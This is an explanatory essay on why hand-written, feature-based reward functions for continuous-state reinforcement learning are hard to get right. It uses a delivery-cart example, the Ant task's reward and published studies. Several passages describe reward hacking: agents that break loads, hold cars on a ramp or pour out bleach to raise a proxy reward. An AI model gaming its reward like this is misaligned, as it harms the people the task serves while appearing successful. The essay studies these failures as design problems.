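# Why hand-written reward functions built from features are hard to get right when states are continuous

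## Rewards, returns and continuous states

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. The program is called the *agent*, and everything it acts on is its *environment*. A designer usually writes a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each moment of the agent's activity, and a learning algorithm searches for behaviour that makes the total as high as possible. As Ding explains in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the designer specifies the goal and leaves the algorithm to find a way to reach it. Much of the method's appeal is that a person can pose a task without knowing how to do it well. However, the algorithm optimises the reward function as written, so a mistake in it affects the behaviour the agent learns.

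### A cart in a corridor

A delivery cart carries parcels along a straight corridor to a door at the far end. Once a second, its control program reads the cart's position x in metres and speed v in metres per second, then picks an acceleration. The pair (x, v) is the *state*, the acceleration is the *action*, and the step from one state to the next is a *transition*. If the cart is at 4.0 metres, moving at 1.0 metre per second, and the program picks an acceleration of 0.2, a second later the cart will be near 5.1 metres and moving at about 1.2 metres per second. Wheels slip and floors are uneven, so the state and action determine only a probability distribution over next states.

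Speed has to be part of the state. The standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process, requires the next state and the reward to depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), this requirement is what makes the state a sufficient summary of the past. Position alone doesn't meet it, because a cart at 4 metres might be parked or rolling at full speed. The requirement also means that no reward function can penalize dropping the parcel if nothing in the state records whether the parcel has fallen off.

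A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. "Speed up to 1 metre per second, hold that, and brake two metres before the door" is a policy. The *reward* is the number the agent receives at each step, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over the run. If the designer sets the reward at −1 for every second until the cart reaches the door, where the run ends, a twelve-second trip has a return of −12 and a fifteen-second trip −15. Because transitions involve chance, algorithms try to maximize the expected return, which is the average over many runs.

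Often the designer also applies a *discount*, a factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives two reasons for using a discount factor γ below 1. It keeps the sum of discounted rewards finite even if the run never ends, provided the rewards are bounded, and it gives the agent a reason to finish sooner. In his example, γ is 0.99 and the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, so arriving in 15 steps is worth 0.86 and arriving in 17 is worth 0.84.

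The discount factor γ is part of the task, not just a technical setting. Murphy points out that with ten decisions a second, a γ of 0.95 corresponds to looking about two seconds ahead. A cart that needs fifteen seconds to cross the corridor would be 150 steps from its goal, and a reward of 1 at the door would be discounted to less than 1/2000 at the start. Almost any small penalty for using the motor would then make it better to stay put. Speeding up the control loop without adjusting γ changes the task, because the same number of steps then covers less time.

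Expected return ranks policies. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes a performance metric in general as a score for each policy, with a higher score meaning a better policy. In reinforcement learning, that score is the expected return. A policy is *optimal* if no other policy beats it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* uses a stronger definition, under which an optimal policy achieves the best possible expected return from every state. If the number of states and actions is finite and γ is below 1, such a policy always exists and can be deterministic.

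With continuous states, an optimal policy is guaranteed to exist only under extra conditions. For example, a reward might rise the closer the cart stops to a wall but drop sharply if it touches. The cart can always stop closer without touching, so policies can keep getting better without any of them being best. This rarely matters in practice, because learning algorithms seldom reach an optimum. They do move towards policies that rank higher under the reward, so the full ranking probably matters more to a designer than which policy is best.

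### Reward, value and policy

Newcomers often confuse the reward function with the *value function*, which gives the return expected from a state onwards under a given policy. If the cart cruises at 1 metre per second and we ignore braking, the value of its state is −12 at twelve metres from the door and −2 at two metres. The reward is −1 in both places because it covers only the current step. Many learning algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state equals, on average, the reward for the current step plus the discounted value of the next state. With no discount, the value at twelve metres is −1 plus −11, or −12.

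The designer writes the reward function, and the algorithm finds the policy. The reward function, the policy and the physics of the corridor then determine the values. If someone stacks boxes along the wall and the cart has to slow down, the value of the starting state might fall from −12 to −20 and a different policy might become optimal, even though the reward function hasn't changed.

The distinction matters because people tend to think about tasks in terms of values. With a reward of −1 a second, states near the door already have high values. Someone who sees that being near the door is a good sign may also reward the cart for being there, but this adds a second goal, which the cart could pursue by waiting next to the door and never going through.

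### Why continuous states force a formula

The cart's position can be 4 metres, or 4.07, or 4.0713. A state made up of real numbers like these is *continuous*. The designer of a reward for a small board game could write it as a table with one row per state and think about each row in turn. Murphy notes that such lookup tables can be used when there are finitely many states and actions. The corridor has infinitely many positions between 4 and 5 metres alone, so no table can list them all.

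If a table listed a reward for each exact state, its rows would go unused. Van Hasselt's *Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces* describes the next state in a continuous problem as an expected value plus random noise, with probabilities attached to regions of states. The chance that a cart in a corridor lands between 5.0 and 5.2 metres may be high, but with smooth noise, the chance that it lands at exactly 5.1 is zero. The cart could cross the corridor a million times and almost surely never repeat a state. A reward for one exact state is therefore useless at the next one unless some rule extends it to neighbouring states.

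Computers store numbers to finitely many digits, so the table of rewards is finite, but two ordinary 32-bit numbers have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations. The designer could instead divide the cart's positions and speeds into cells and write one reward for each cell. If the corridor is 20 metres long and the cart's top speed is 2 metres per second, cells of one centimetre by one centimetre per second make 400,000 entries. A computer can easily hold that many, but a person could hardly think about each. The count then multiplies with every further quantity in the state. Van Hasselt's test problem, a cart that balances two poles, takes six numbers to describe, and dividing the range of each into a hundred intervals would make a trillion cells.

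Using larger cells reduces their number but loses information, and cells small enough to express the reward exactly can still be too large for choosing actions. Another of van Hasselt's examples shows this. An agent on a line starts at 1 and must move two units left or right at each step. It earns +1 when it moves from a point strictly between −2 and 2, and −1 when it moves from anywhere else, so its best policy is to alternate between 1 and −1. Three cells, the middle and the two sides, are enough to express this reward exactly. But an agent that observes only its cell can't tell 1 from −1, so it doesn't know which way to move.

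Continuous state spaces have infinitely many states, so the designer writes a formula that computes the reward from the state and the action, most often a weighted sum of *features*. A feature is a number computed from the state or action that the designer thinks matters, such as speed or distance to an obstacle. A table that divides the states into cells and gives each cell a reward is also such a formula, with one feature per cell. The formula assigns a reward to every state, including those the designer never considered.

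A reward formula is convenient because it covers every speed, but that includes speeds the designer never considered. Suppose the designer wants to discourage haste and writes the reward per second as −1 − 0.1v², with speeds of around 1 metre per second in mind. Ignoring the time to speed up and brake, a twelve-metre trip at 1 metre per second takes twelve seconds and has a return of −13.2. The same trip at 3 metres per second takes four seconds and has a return of −7.6. Under this formula, a cart gets a higher return by speeding down the corridor, which the designer may never have pictured. With a table, somebody would have had to fill in the row for 3 metres per second.

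Reinforcement learning algorithms also use features to approximate value functions, because they cannot store a separate value for each continuous state. An algorithm may write the value function as a weighted sum, V(s) = θ·φ(s), where φ(s) is the list of features and θ the list of weights. For the two-pole cart, van Hasselt observes that six weights can then replace an infinite table, although many value functions no longer fit this form. This use of features is easy to confuse with a reward built from features, since the two look the same on paper. However, the algorithm adjusts the weights in a value function to fit the rewards that the agent collects, so an error shows up as a bad prediction. The designer chooses the weights in a hand-written reward, and nothing that happens during training can show them to be wrong, because they define what counts as success.

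### Costs in control engineering

Control engineers work on many of the same problems, but they minimise *cost* where reinforcement learning researchers maximise reward. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) states that if the cost at each step is c = −r, the expected discounted sum of costs is the negative of the value. For the cart, a reward of −1 per second is a cost of 1 per second.

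Control engineers also call the agent the controller, the environment the system or "plant", and an action a control. The two vocabularies differ enough that *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) includes a glossary between them. Control tasks usually involve reaching a target state where the cost is zero, so engineers tend to assume that costs are positive everywhere else, whereas rewards in reinforcement learning can be positive or negative. These differences don't affect how hard the function is to write. Knox and colleagues treat designing a reward and designing a cost as one problem, and what engineers have learned about choosing costs applies to rewards too.

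### True reward and proxy reward

The people who use the building want parcels to arrive soon and undamaged, and they want the cart not to hit anyone or block the corridor. They don't care about the −1 per second itself. The *true reward* would rank behaviour as the designer, or those affected, want it ranked. The *proxy reward* is the one that the designer writes down and the algorithm optimises. Hand-written formulas are one source of proxies, and *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lists a second, rewards that a program infers from human feedback.

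The true reward is partly an idealisation. For a self-driving car, Knox and colleagues list passengers, pedestrians, nearby residents, manufacturers and regulators among those with a stake, and they expect the right weight for each to vary by region. There may be several true rewards, depending on whom one asks. The term is still useful because a designer can recognise that a proxy is wrong, for example when it rewards a cart for knocking people over to save two seconds, without being able to write down the right reward.

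How should one measure the difference? *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* subtracts the true reward from the proxy at each state and action. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also defines a numerical gap, but its test for *reward misspecification* is whether the proxy fails to preserve the order of preference that the true reward implies. For hand-written rewards the ordering seems the better test. Pretend for a moment that −1 per second is the true reward for the cart. A proxy of −100 per second differs from it by 99 at every step, and yet it ranks all policies in the same order. A proxy of +1 per second differs by only 2. Under that one, each extra second in the corridor earns something, and the best policy is never to reach the door. (If runs went on for ever and γ were below 1, adding the same constant to every reward would be harmless,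 since it would raise the return of every policy equally.)

Training uses only the proxy reward, so a rising return is no evidence that the true reward is also rising. When an agent gains proxy reward in a way that lowers the true reward, researchers call it reward hacking or specification gaming. In a laboratory, they can write both reward functions and compare them. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) builds a gap between the two rewards into a small simulated world, so that the effect of a remedy on the gap can be measured exactly. A designer with a real cart has no true reward function to compare with the proxy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends logging measures of the actual task separately from the training reward. For the cart, these might be deliveries, damaged parcels and near misses. Such logging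 helps only with the failures that somebody thought to measure.

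## Writing a reward as a weighted sum of features

The reward −1 − 0.1v² that made the cart rush has two parts, a charge for every second and a charge for speed, and the designer has to decide how large each should be. In general, a weighted sum of features φ₁(s), φ₂(s), …, φₖ(s) has the form:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s) = w·φ(s)

The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. In the cart's reward, the features are −1 and −v², and the weights are 1 and 0.1. The minus signs are in the features so that each weight measures the size of a penalty. Raising v² by one unit for a second reduces the total reward as much as a delay of a tenth of a second.

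Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the reward for highway driving as a weighted sum of features. The features might indicate whether the car has just hit another one or whether it is in the middle lane, and the weights set how much each feature counts. They add that features can just as easily depend on the action as well as the state. Robot designers use such features when they penalize motor effort.

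### What "linear" means here

Researchers call such a reward linear because it is linear in its features, but each feature can be any function of the state. The cart's penalty, for example, grows with the square of its speed. *CARO* (2026), which trains a four-legged robot to walk, uses a reward with 14 terms. One squares the gap between the robot's height and 0.36 metres, and another counts collisions above a small force. A third rewards the robot for matching a commanded velocity with exp(−error²/σ), which is 1 at a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the error grows. The main feature in *HLO-AMP* (2026), where a humanoid robot moves boxes, switches between five expressions as the robot walks to the box, lifts it, carries it, puts it down and lets go.

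Any reward function can be written as a weighted sum of features, because the whole function can be a single feature with a weight of 1. The form therefore restricts the reward only once the list of features is fixed. Changing a number inside a feature, such as the width σ, changes the feature itself, so the results below about changing weights don't cover it. *Around the World* (2026), about a four-legged robot weighing 270 grams, sets σ to 0.005 in its forward-speed term, so an error of 0.1 metres per second cuts the term to 14% of its maximum. If σ were 1, the same error would cut it only to 99%.

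### From weights to returns

The linear form has a useful consequence, which takes only a few lines to derive. Write s₀, s₁, s₂, … for the states that the agent passes through under a policy π, and E for the average over many runs. The expected return is then:

E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …]

= E[w·φ(s₀) + γ w·φ(s₁) + γ² w·φ(s₂) + …]

= E[w·(φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …)]

= w·E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

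= w·μ(π)

The second line substitutes the definition of the reward. The third moves the weights outside the sum because they are the same at every step, and the fourth moves them outside the average because they are the same in every run. What remains, μ(π), is a list of the policy's totals for each feature, which Abbeel and Ng call feature expectations. These totals must be finite, as any return must. Abbeel and Ng state the result for finitely many states, but no step in the derivation depends on the number of states, so it also holds for continuous states.

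The weights therefore affect a policy's return only through μ(π). A policy for a robot may be a neural network with a million parameters, but if the reward has 14 features, 14 totals settle its return under any choice of weights. Two policies with the same totals always tie. Suppose one cart covers the first half of a 100-metre corridor at 4 metres per second and the second half at 8, and another cart does the reverse. Both take 18.75 seconds and both have a v² total of 600. If the door opens onto a busy hallway, the designer may much prefer the cart that arrives slowly, but no pair of weights on time and v² can express this. (With discounting the totals would differ, though for reasons that have nothing to do with the hallway.)

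*It's a matter of timescale* (2026) points out that a linear rule, such as a weighted sum, gives the same best policy whether it is applied to the features at each step, to the totals of each run, or to the totals averaged over many runs. With a nonlinear rule, these three choices can lead to different policies.

### The cart's best speed

Let the cart cross the whole 100 metres at a constant speed v, with no discount, and ignore the time it needs to speed up and brake. The reward per second is −w₁ − w₂v². The trip takes 100/v seconds, so the total for the time feature is −100/v and the total for the speed feature is −v² × 100/v, or −100v. Multiplying each by its weight gives the return:

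−100(w₁/v + w₂v)

A faster cart pays less for time and more for speed. To find the best balance, set the derivative with respect to v to zero, which gives w₁/v² = w₂, or

v = √(w₁/w₂)

At this speed the two penalties are equal and the return is −200√(w₁w₂). With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.04, the best speed is 5 metres per second. The cart takes 20 seconds, the time and speed penalties are 20 each, and the return is −40.

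| Speed (m/s) | Time (s) | Total of v² | Return with w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 40 | 250 | −50 |
| 4 | 25 | 400 | −41 |
| 5 | 20 | 500 | −40 |
| 6.25 | 16 | 625 | −41 |
| 10 | 10 | 1000 | −50 |

The best speed doesn't depend on the corridor's length, and the cart would gain nothing by varying its speed, because the penalty for each metre is w₁/v + w₂v and the same speed minimises it everywhere. With weights of 1 and 0.1, that speed is √10, or about 3.2 metres per second, so the cart that rushed at 3 was close to optimal. A designer who wanted 1 metre per second would have needed equal weights.

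Once the designer has measured a policy's feature totals, they can calculate its return under new weights without running the cart again. If they double w₂ to 0.08, the return of the 5-metre-per-second policy drops from −40 to −60. But the best speed also falls, to about 3.5 metres per second with a return of −56.6, and in a task without a simple formula, only a new search would find the new best policy. *It's a matter of timescale* describes *successor features*, which are feature totals computed from each starting state and action. They let a program reuse what it learned under one set of weights when the weights change. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) traces the idea to 1993 and notes that later researchers extended it to large continuous state spaces.

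### Why researchers chose this form

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell used the linear form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Unlike a designer, who writes a reward function to produce behaviour, they took behaviour as given and looked for a reward function under which it would be optimal. With finitely many states, they could treat the reward as a list of unknown numbers, one per state. With continuous states, they would have to search through all possible functions, which is impractical. Writing the reward as a weighted sum of known features leaves only the k weights to find.

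When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the requirement that policy A do at least as well as policy B becomes w·μ(A) ≥ w·μ(B), a linear inequality in the weights. Linear programming, a standard method for optimising under such inequalities, can then find suitable weights efficiently.

Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, summarize Ng and Russell's case for the linear form. It was necessary to keep computation feasible and generally sufficient because the features could absorb any nonlinearity. It also suited an algorithm that works from a representative sample of states and adds a penalty when it can't satisfy a constraint. These reasons are mostly computational, and they don't show that what people want from a car or a robot is a weighted sum of a few convenient quantities. The claim that the linear form is sufficient also assumes good features, which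 Ng and Russell's algorithm takes as given but a designer has to invent.

*Learning from humans* (The Gradient, 2018), an introduction to this work, suggests that a program could store a car's average speed as a feature instead of its location at every moment. This replaces thousands of numbers with one, but it leaves out how the speed varied, so a smooth drive and a jerky one can have the same average. The average would also have to be part of the state, since the car's current position and speed don't determine it.

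### Why it is still in use

Most of the computational reasons still apply. In 2026, Shi and Knox chose a linear reward because people can interpret it, because successor features depend on it, and because their method for fitting weights to people's preferences relies on the geometry of linear inequalities. Interpretability probably matters most to someone writing a reward by hand. If a robot drags its feet, the designer can look for the term that penalizes foot slip and raise its weight.

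Recent robotics papers print such rewards as tables, with a row for each feature and a column of weights. *CARO* has 14 terms, and *HLO-AMP*, which calls its training objective a weighted sum, has 11. Modern AI methods can also choose the weights while keeping the weighted-sum form. In *SUN* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent breaks a task such as opening a drawer into conditions, one of which might be that the gripper lines up with the handle. Each condition has a cost, and the agent adjusts the weights on these costs as it monitors training.

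For robots that handle objects, however, large pretrained models are a serious alternative to hand-written rewards. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods that use these models to judge a robot's behaviour from inputs such as a video and an instruction. Designers used to write a separate reward for each task, typically a distance to a target plus a condition for success, such as a bowl resting on a plate with the gripper open. A general-purpose robot requires more of this work with every task it takes on, while a single evaluator can serve many tasks. For a robot that only has to walk, by contrast, the designer can reuse one table of reward terms for a long time.

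### Changes that leave the best policy alone

Multiplying every weight by the same positive number c turns each return w·μ(π) into c times w·μ(π), so all policies keep their order. With weights of 100 and 4 in place of 1 and 0.04, the cart's return is −4000 instead of −40, and its best speed is still 5 metres per second. Only the ratios between weights matter. As Shi and Knox put it, the weights have a direction but no meaningful length, so a reward with k features leaves the designer k − 1 numbers to choose. (A negative c would reverse the order, and zero would make every policy tie.)

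Some designers control the overall scale of the weights in the formula itself. Wang and colleagues divide the weighted sum of costs by the sum of the weights, so doubling all the weights leaves the score unchanged. Their agent can shift emphasis between the conditions for opening the drawer without making the whole score larger relative to the other terms in the reward. In *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2026), the software multiplies all the weights by the length of a simulation step. This keeps the reward per second steady if the step length changes, and it doesn't affect the best policy for a given step length.

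The scale of the rewards can still matter during training. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyses, among other policies, one that picks each action with a probability that grows exponentially with the return it leads to. If two actions differ by 0.1 in return and the policy's sensitivity is set to 1, it is about 1.1 times as likely to pick the better action as the worse one. If all rewards are multiplied by 100, it is about 22,000 times as likely. The best policy is the same in both cases, but an agent that picks actions this way would explore far less with the larger rewards.

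Adding a constant b to the reward at every step can change which policy is best. If every run lasts T steps whatever the agent does, each policy gains b × T and the order stays the same. If some policies finish sooner than others, each gains b times the length of its own run, so the order can change. The cart's time penalty is itself a constant per second, so adding 0.75 per second to the reward lowers w₁ from 1 to 0.25, and the best speed drops from 5 to 2.5 metres per second. Adding 1 removes the time penalty, so a slower cart always beats a faster one and there is no best speed.

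Designers sometimes add a constant for exactly this effect. *HLO-AMP* includes an "alive bonus" of 5 per step to discourage behaviour that ends the run early, such as falling over. The main task term contributes at most 10 per step, so staying up is worth half as much as doing the task perfectly. If all runs lasted equally long, the bonus would have no influence on the best policy. (Potential-based shaping, which adds terms that nearly cancel over a run, also preserves the best policies, as Ng and colleagues proved in 1999.)

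### The reward of a simulated walking task

Gymnasium's *Ant* is a test task that comes with a complete hand-written reward. Gymnasium is a library of tasks for trying out learning algorithms, and the "ant" is a simulated four-legged robot, 75 centimetres tall, with eight motorised joints. Its state, as the agent observes it, consists of 105 real numbers, and its goal is to move forward. In the current version, Ant-v5, the reward at each step is the sum of four terms:

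| Term | Feature | Default weight | Most it can add or subtract per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy bonus | 1 while the torso is between 0.2 and 1.0 metres high and all state values are finite | +1 | +1 |
| Forward reward | Forward speed in metres per second | +1 | No fixed limit |
| Control cost | Sum of the squares of the eight joint torques, each from −1 to 1 | −0.5 | −4 |
| Contact cost | Sum of the squares of 78 contact-force values, each cut off at −1 and 1 | −0.0005 | −0.039 |

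The weights alone are a poor guide to how much each term matters. The control cost has half the weight of the forward reward, yet an ant that used full torque in every joint would lose as much reward as it gained by running at 4 metres per second. Over a full run of 1000 steps, the contact cost can subtract at most 39 points, while the healthy bonus can add 1000.

A run normally ends as soon as the ant is unhealthy, so runs differ in length and the healthy bonus affects which policies do well. Leaving out the two costs, an ant that stands still for all 1000 steps has a return of 1000, while one that runs at 3 metres per second and falls after 200 steps has a return of 200 + 600 = 800. Without the bonus, the returns would be 0 and 600. The standing ant scores higher only when the bonus is above 0.75 per step. Gymnasium lists a default of 1 but gives no reason for it or for the other weights,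 and users can change all of them.

The code hasn't always matched the written reward, either. Before version 5, a bug gave the healthy bonus even on steps when the ant was unhealthy. This made little difference under the default settings, because the run ended once the ant became unhealthy. The previous version also left out the contact cost unless the user switched it on, so two researchers who both report results on "Ant" may have used slightly different rewards.

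The table has no row for sideways movement. MO-Gymnasium, a related library that reports the parts of a reward separately, includes an ant task with both forward and sideways speed. It recovers the standard task by giving forward speed a weight of 1 and sideways speed a weight of 0. The standard reward therefore doesn't penalize an ant for the drift itself when it veers to one side. Leaving any other feature out of the sum likewise has the same effect as giving it a weight of 0.

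## Why the list of features is hard to get right

The Ant reward leaves out sideways drift, and most hand-written rewards leave out much more. A designer can add more features to try to cover what is missing, but a list long enough to cover every state has too many weights to set by hand.

### A few features or a million

People understand speed and trip time, so a designer can judge roughly how much weight to give each. For example, the people who receive the parcels can say whether they would wait ten seconds longer for a cart that moves more gently. But five or ten such features describe only part of what happens in a corridor, and whatever they don't describe has no effect on the reward.

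The designer could instead divide the state space into small cells and give each cell its own feature, which would cover every state. However, dividing each of the two-pole cart's six numbers into only ten intervals makes a million cells, each with a weight to choose. At one minute per weight and 2,000 working hours a year, that would take more than eight years. Ten intervals per number are also coarse. If a cart's speed ranges from 0 to 10 metres per second and its load breaks at 6.5, the interval from 6 to 7 gives the same reward to safe and destructive speeds.

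*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) describes a finite list of features as a truncation. Expressing every possible reward function takes infinitely many features, and the designer keeps a few of them. This limit applies however the program combines the features, so replacing the weighted sum with a neural network doesn't restore the missing ones. Bobu and colleagues consider it impossible to name every relevant feature in advance for most real tasks.

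A program can also learn a reward directly from the raw state, but it then needs a lot of varied data. Suppose a person shows a robot arm once how to carry a cup around a laptop. As Bobu and colleagues point out, the person might want to protect the laptop, but they might also want the cup upright or simply like curved paths. One demonstration fits all three. (Their own method has people teach the robot one feature at a time.)

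A list of features can be incomplete even when its designer was careful. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare such a list to a contract. Lawyers routinely leave contracts incomplete because a complete one would be impossible or too expensive to write, some terms cost too much to enforce, and the parties expect to learn more later. Reward designers face similar obstacles. Someone who writes the cart's reward in May can't include a feature for the glass cabinet that arrives in June. The paper concludes that specifying a reward perfectly is routinely impossible, and that researchers should design systems on the assumption that a gap will remain between the written reward and the intended one.

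### Four faults

The most obvious fault is a missing feature. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) argued that a reward which covers one aspect of a large environment "implicitly expresses indifference" about the rest. In its example, a robot has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in the way. If the reward counts only the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. Because a missing feature in effect has a weight of 0, even a tiny gain in some other feature outweighs any loss in the missing one. A robot that saves a hundredth of a second by breaking the vase ranks above one that goes around it.

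The designer can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but Amodei and colleagues note that the robot could cause many other problems, such as shorting out an electrical socket or damaging the walls, and that it may not be feasible to list them all. Amodei and colleagues also expect side effects to be harmful on average, because the existing state of the room may reflect what people want.

Knox and colleagues name eight kinds of outcome that matter in driving, including progress, collisions, obeying the law, wear on the car and the passengers' experience. California's regulator asks companies how many miles their test cars drive per "disengagement", meaning that the autonomous mode switches off or a safety driver takes over. This covers only distance and one kind of bad event. If a reward function includes progress but not the passengers' experience, the car may learn to accelerate and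 brake harshly.

A redundant feature counts an outcome that another feature already counts. Knox and colleagues give the example of a reward that penalizes both collisions and repair costs, which counts damage to the car twice. In a weighted sum, the weights on the shared part add up. Suppose the cart's designer chose the weight of 0.04 on v² to account for wear on the wheels, and a colleague later adds a maintenance charge that also comes to 0.04v² per second. The combined weight of 0.08 penalizes wear twice as heavily as either of them intended, and the best speed falls from 5 to about 3.5 metres per second.

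Deleting either the collision penalty or the repair costs may not work, because the collision penalty also covers injuries and repair costs also cover wear from rough driving. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, damage to other objects, and repairs to the car, and counting the repairs only once. Shi and Knox leave the choice of features to an algorithm, which requires a diagram of which quantities affect which.

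Another fault is using a stand-in, a feature that measures something related to what the designer wants rather than the thing itself. Amodei and colleagues imagine an office-cleaning robot that normally gets more done the more bleach it uses. If the designer rewards bleach use, the robot can earn reward by pouring bleach down the drain. Bleach use rose with the amount of work done only because the robot was using the bleach to clean.

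*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) uses high average speed as a stand-in for short commutes. Suppose nine cars are on a highway and a tenth is on the ramp. If the tenth car merges, the others slow down and all ten drive at 15 metres per second. If it stays on the ramp, the other nine drive at 20 and the average over all ten is 18. The average is therefore higher when the tenth car stays on the ramp, even though its driver never gets to work. Some agents that Pan and colleagues trained on average speed did hold cars back in this way.

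A stand-in for the goal can also be a useful intermediate stage on the way to it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a case where reaching the goal earns a large reward M but then keeps the agent in an ordinary state for a long time. If that time lasts 100 steps and earns nothing, an agent that keeps returning to the goal averages about M/100 per step. If the reward function also gives M/20 for each step spent at the intermediate stage, the agent gets more reward by staying there permanently.

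Shi and Knox try to avoid poor stand-ins by asking why each objective matters. "Avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both matter because they save time, so the designer can measure trip duration instead. If an agent could game a stand-in, they recommend using several, so that gaming all of them would require something close to the behaviour the designer wants. This should help, but an agent can still do badly on some stand-ins, because in a weighted sum a large gain on one can outweigh losses on the others.

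The last fault is a feature that covers too narrow a region. A city that finds it too expensive to monitor traffic speed everywhere might monitor only its highways, and Pan and colleagues point out that this would push congestion onto local streets. Similarly, suppose the equipment that measures the cart's speed covers only the first 80 metres of the 100-metre corridor. The cart's best speed over those 80 metres would be 5 metres per second. In the last 20 metres, the reward function would still penalize time but not speed, so the cart would go as fast as its motor allows, which is also where people come through the door.

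These faults overlap. A feature with too narrow a scope is missing everywhere outside that scope, and Pan and colleagues group stand-ins and some missing features together as "ontological" errors. The distinctions are still useful because the remedies differ. A designer has to discover a missing feature, whereas a redundant one is already on the list.

### A load that breaks

Suppose the cart carries glassware that breaks if the speed exceeds 6 metres per second. The designer doesn't know this, and no feature records whether the cart has exceeded that limit. The penalty on v² can't substitute for such a feature because it rises smoothly through the limit, from about 1.39 points per second of travel at 5.9 metres per second to about 1.49 at 6.1.

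With weights of 1 on time and 0.04 on v², the cart travels at 5 metres per second and every load arrives intact. The reward is already faulty, because it would give a broken load and an intact one the same return at the same speed. But the designer could watch a thousand deliveries without noticing the fault, because the optimal policy stays well below the speeds at which loads break.

Then the designer raises the time weight to 4 for urgent jobs. The best speed is now √(4/0.04), or 10 metres per second.

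| Speed (m/s) | Time (s) | Return with weights of 4 and 0.04 | Load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | −100 | intact |
| 6 | 16.7 | −90.7 | intact |
| 10 | 10 | −80 | broken |

Every urgent delivery arrives broken, yet has the highest return of the three. Raising the time weight was reasonable, because time is worth more on an urgent job. The designer could have raised it to 1.44 without breaking anything, since the best speed would then have been exactly 6, so a small trial increase would have looked safe.

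Once the designer finds out that the cart is breaking loads, they can add a feature for this, provided the state records whether the load is broken. They also have to choose a weight for the feature. The cart gains 10.7 points by travelling at 10 metres per second instead of 6, so it would still break every load if the penalty were 10 points each.

### When leaving something out becomes costly

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked under what conditions an incomplete reward must eventually do harm. They describe the state of the world as a list of L attributes, which are all the things people care about. The true reward depends on the current state, rather than on a sum over a run, and rises with every attribute. The proxy reward includes only some of the attributes and rises with each one it includes.

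The model also assumes that the attributes draw on a shared budget, which could be money, space or attention. Raising an attribute uses some of the budget, and lowering it frees some. Each attribute has a minimum value. Finally, the model assumes that the robot keeps changing the world until the proxy reward reaches its maximum, or forever if the reward can grow without limit.

If the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits has reached its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes. That would increase the proxy reward, so the state wouldn't be final. This holds for any weights on the included attributes, so better weights can't prevent it.

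Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that this outcome isn't necessarily bad, since the floor may be tolerable. Their main theorem therefore needs two further conditions. The first is that changing the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. More exactly, for every level of true reward, the possible states that reach that level must form a compact (closed and bounded) set. This typically holds because of diminishing returns. The second condition is that some omitted attribute has a low enough floor. For any level of true reward, a low enough floor guarantees that continued optimisation will push true reward below that level. This is true of every incomplete proxy and every optimisation method.

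Their example is a system that recommends content online. The designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true reward is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The proxy reward includes only revenue and quality, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, the system starts with revenue and quality at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, and it always uses the whole budget of 100.

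| Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first both rewards rise, because the system was earning too little revenue. The true reward peaks at 20 and then falls below its starting value. The largest drop, about 12% of the true reward, comes with the final 1% increase in the proxy. A designer who saw only the first two rows would have concluded that the proxy worked well.

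The true reward in this example never falls below 14.1, because the lower bounds are zero. Outcomes can be "arbitrarily bad" only if an omitted attribute can get arbitrarily worse, and many of the things designers leave out can only get so bad. For example, if a cart's reward ignores scuff marks on the wall, the worst result is a badly scuffed wall.

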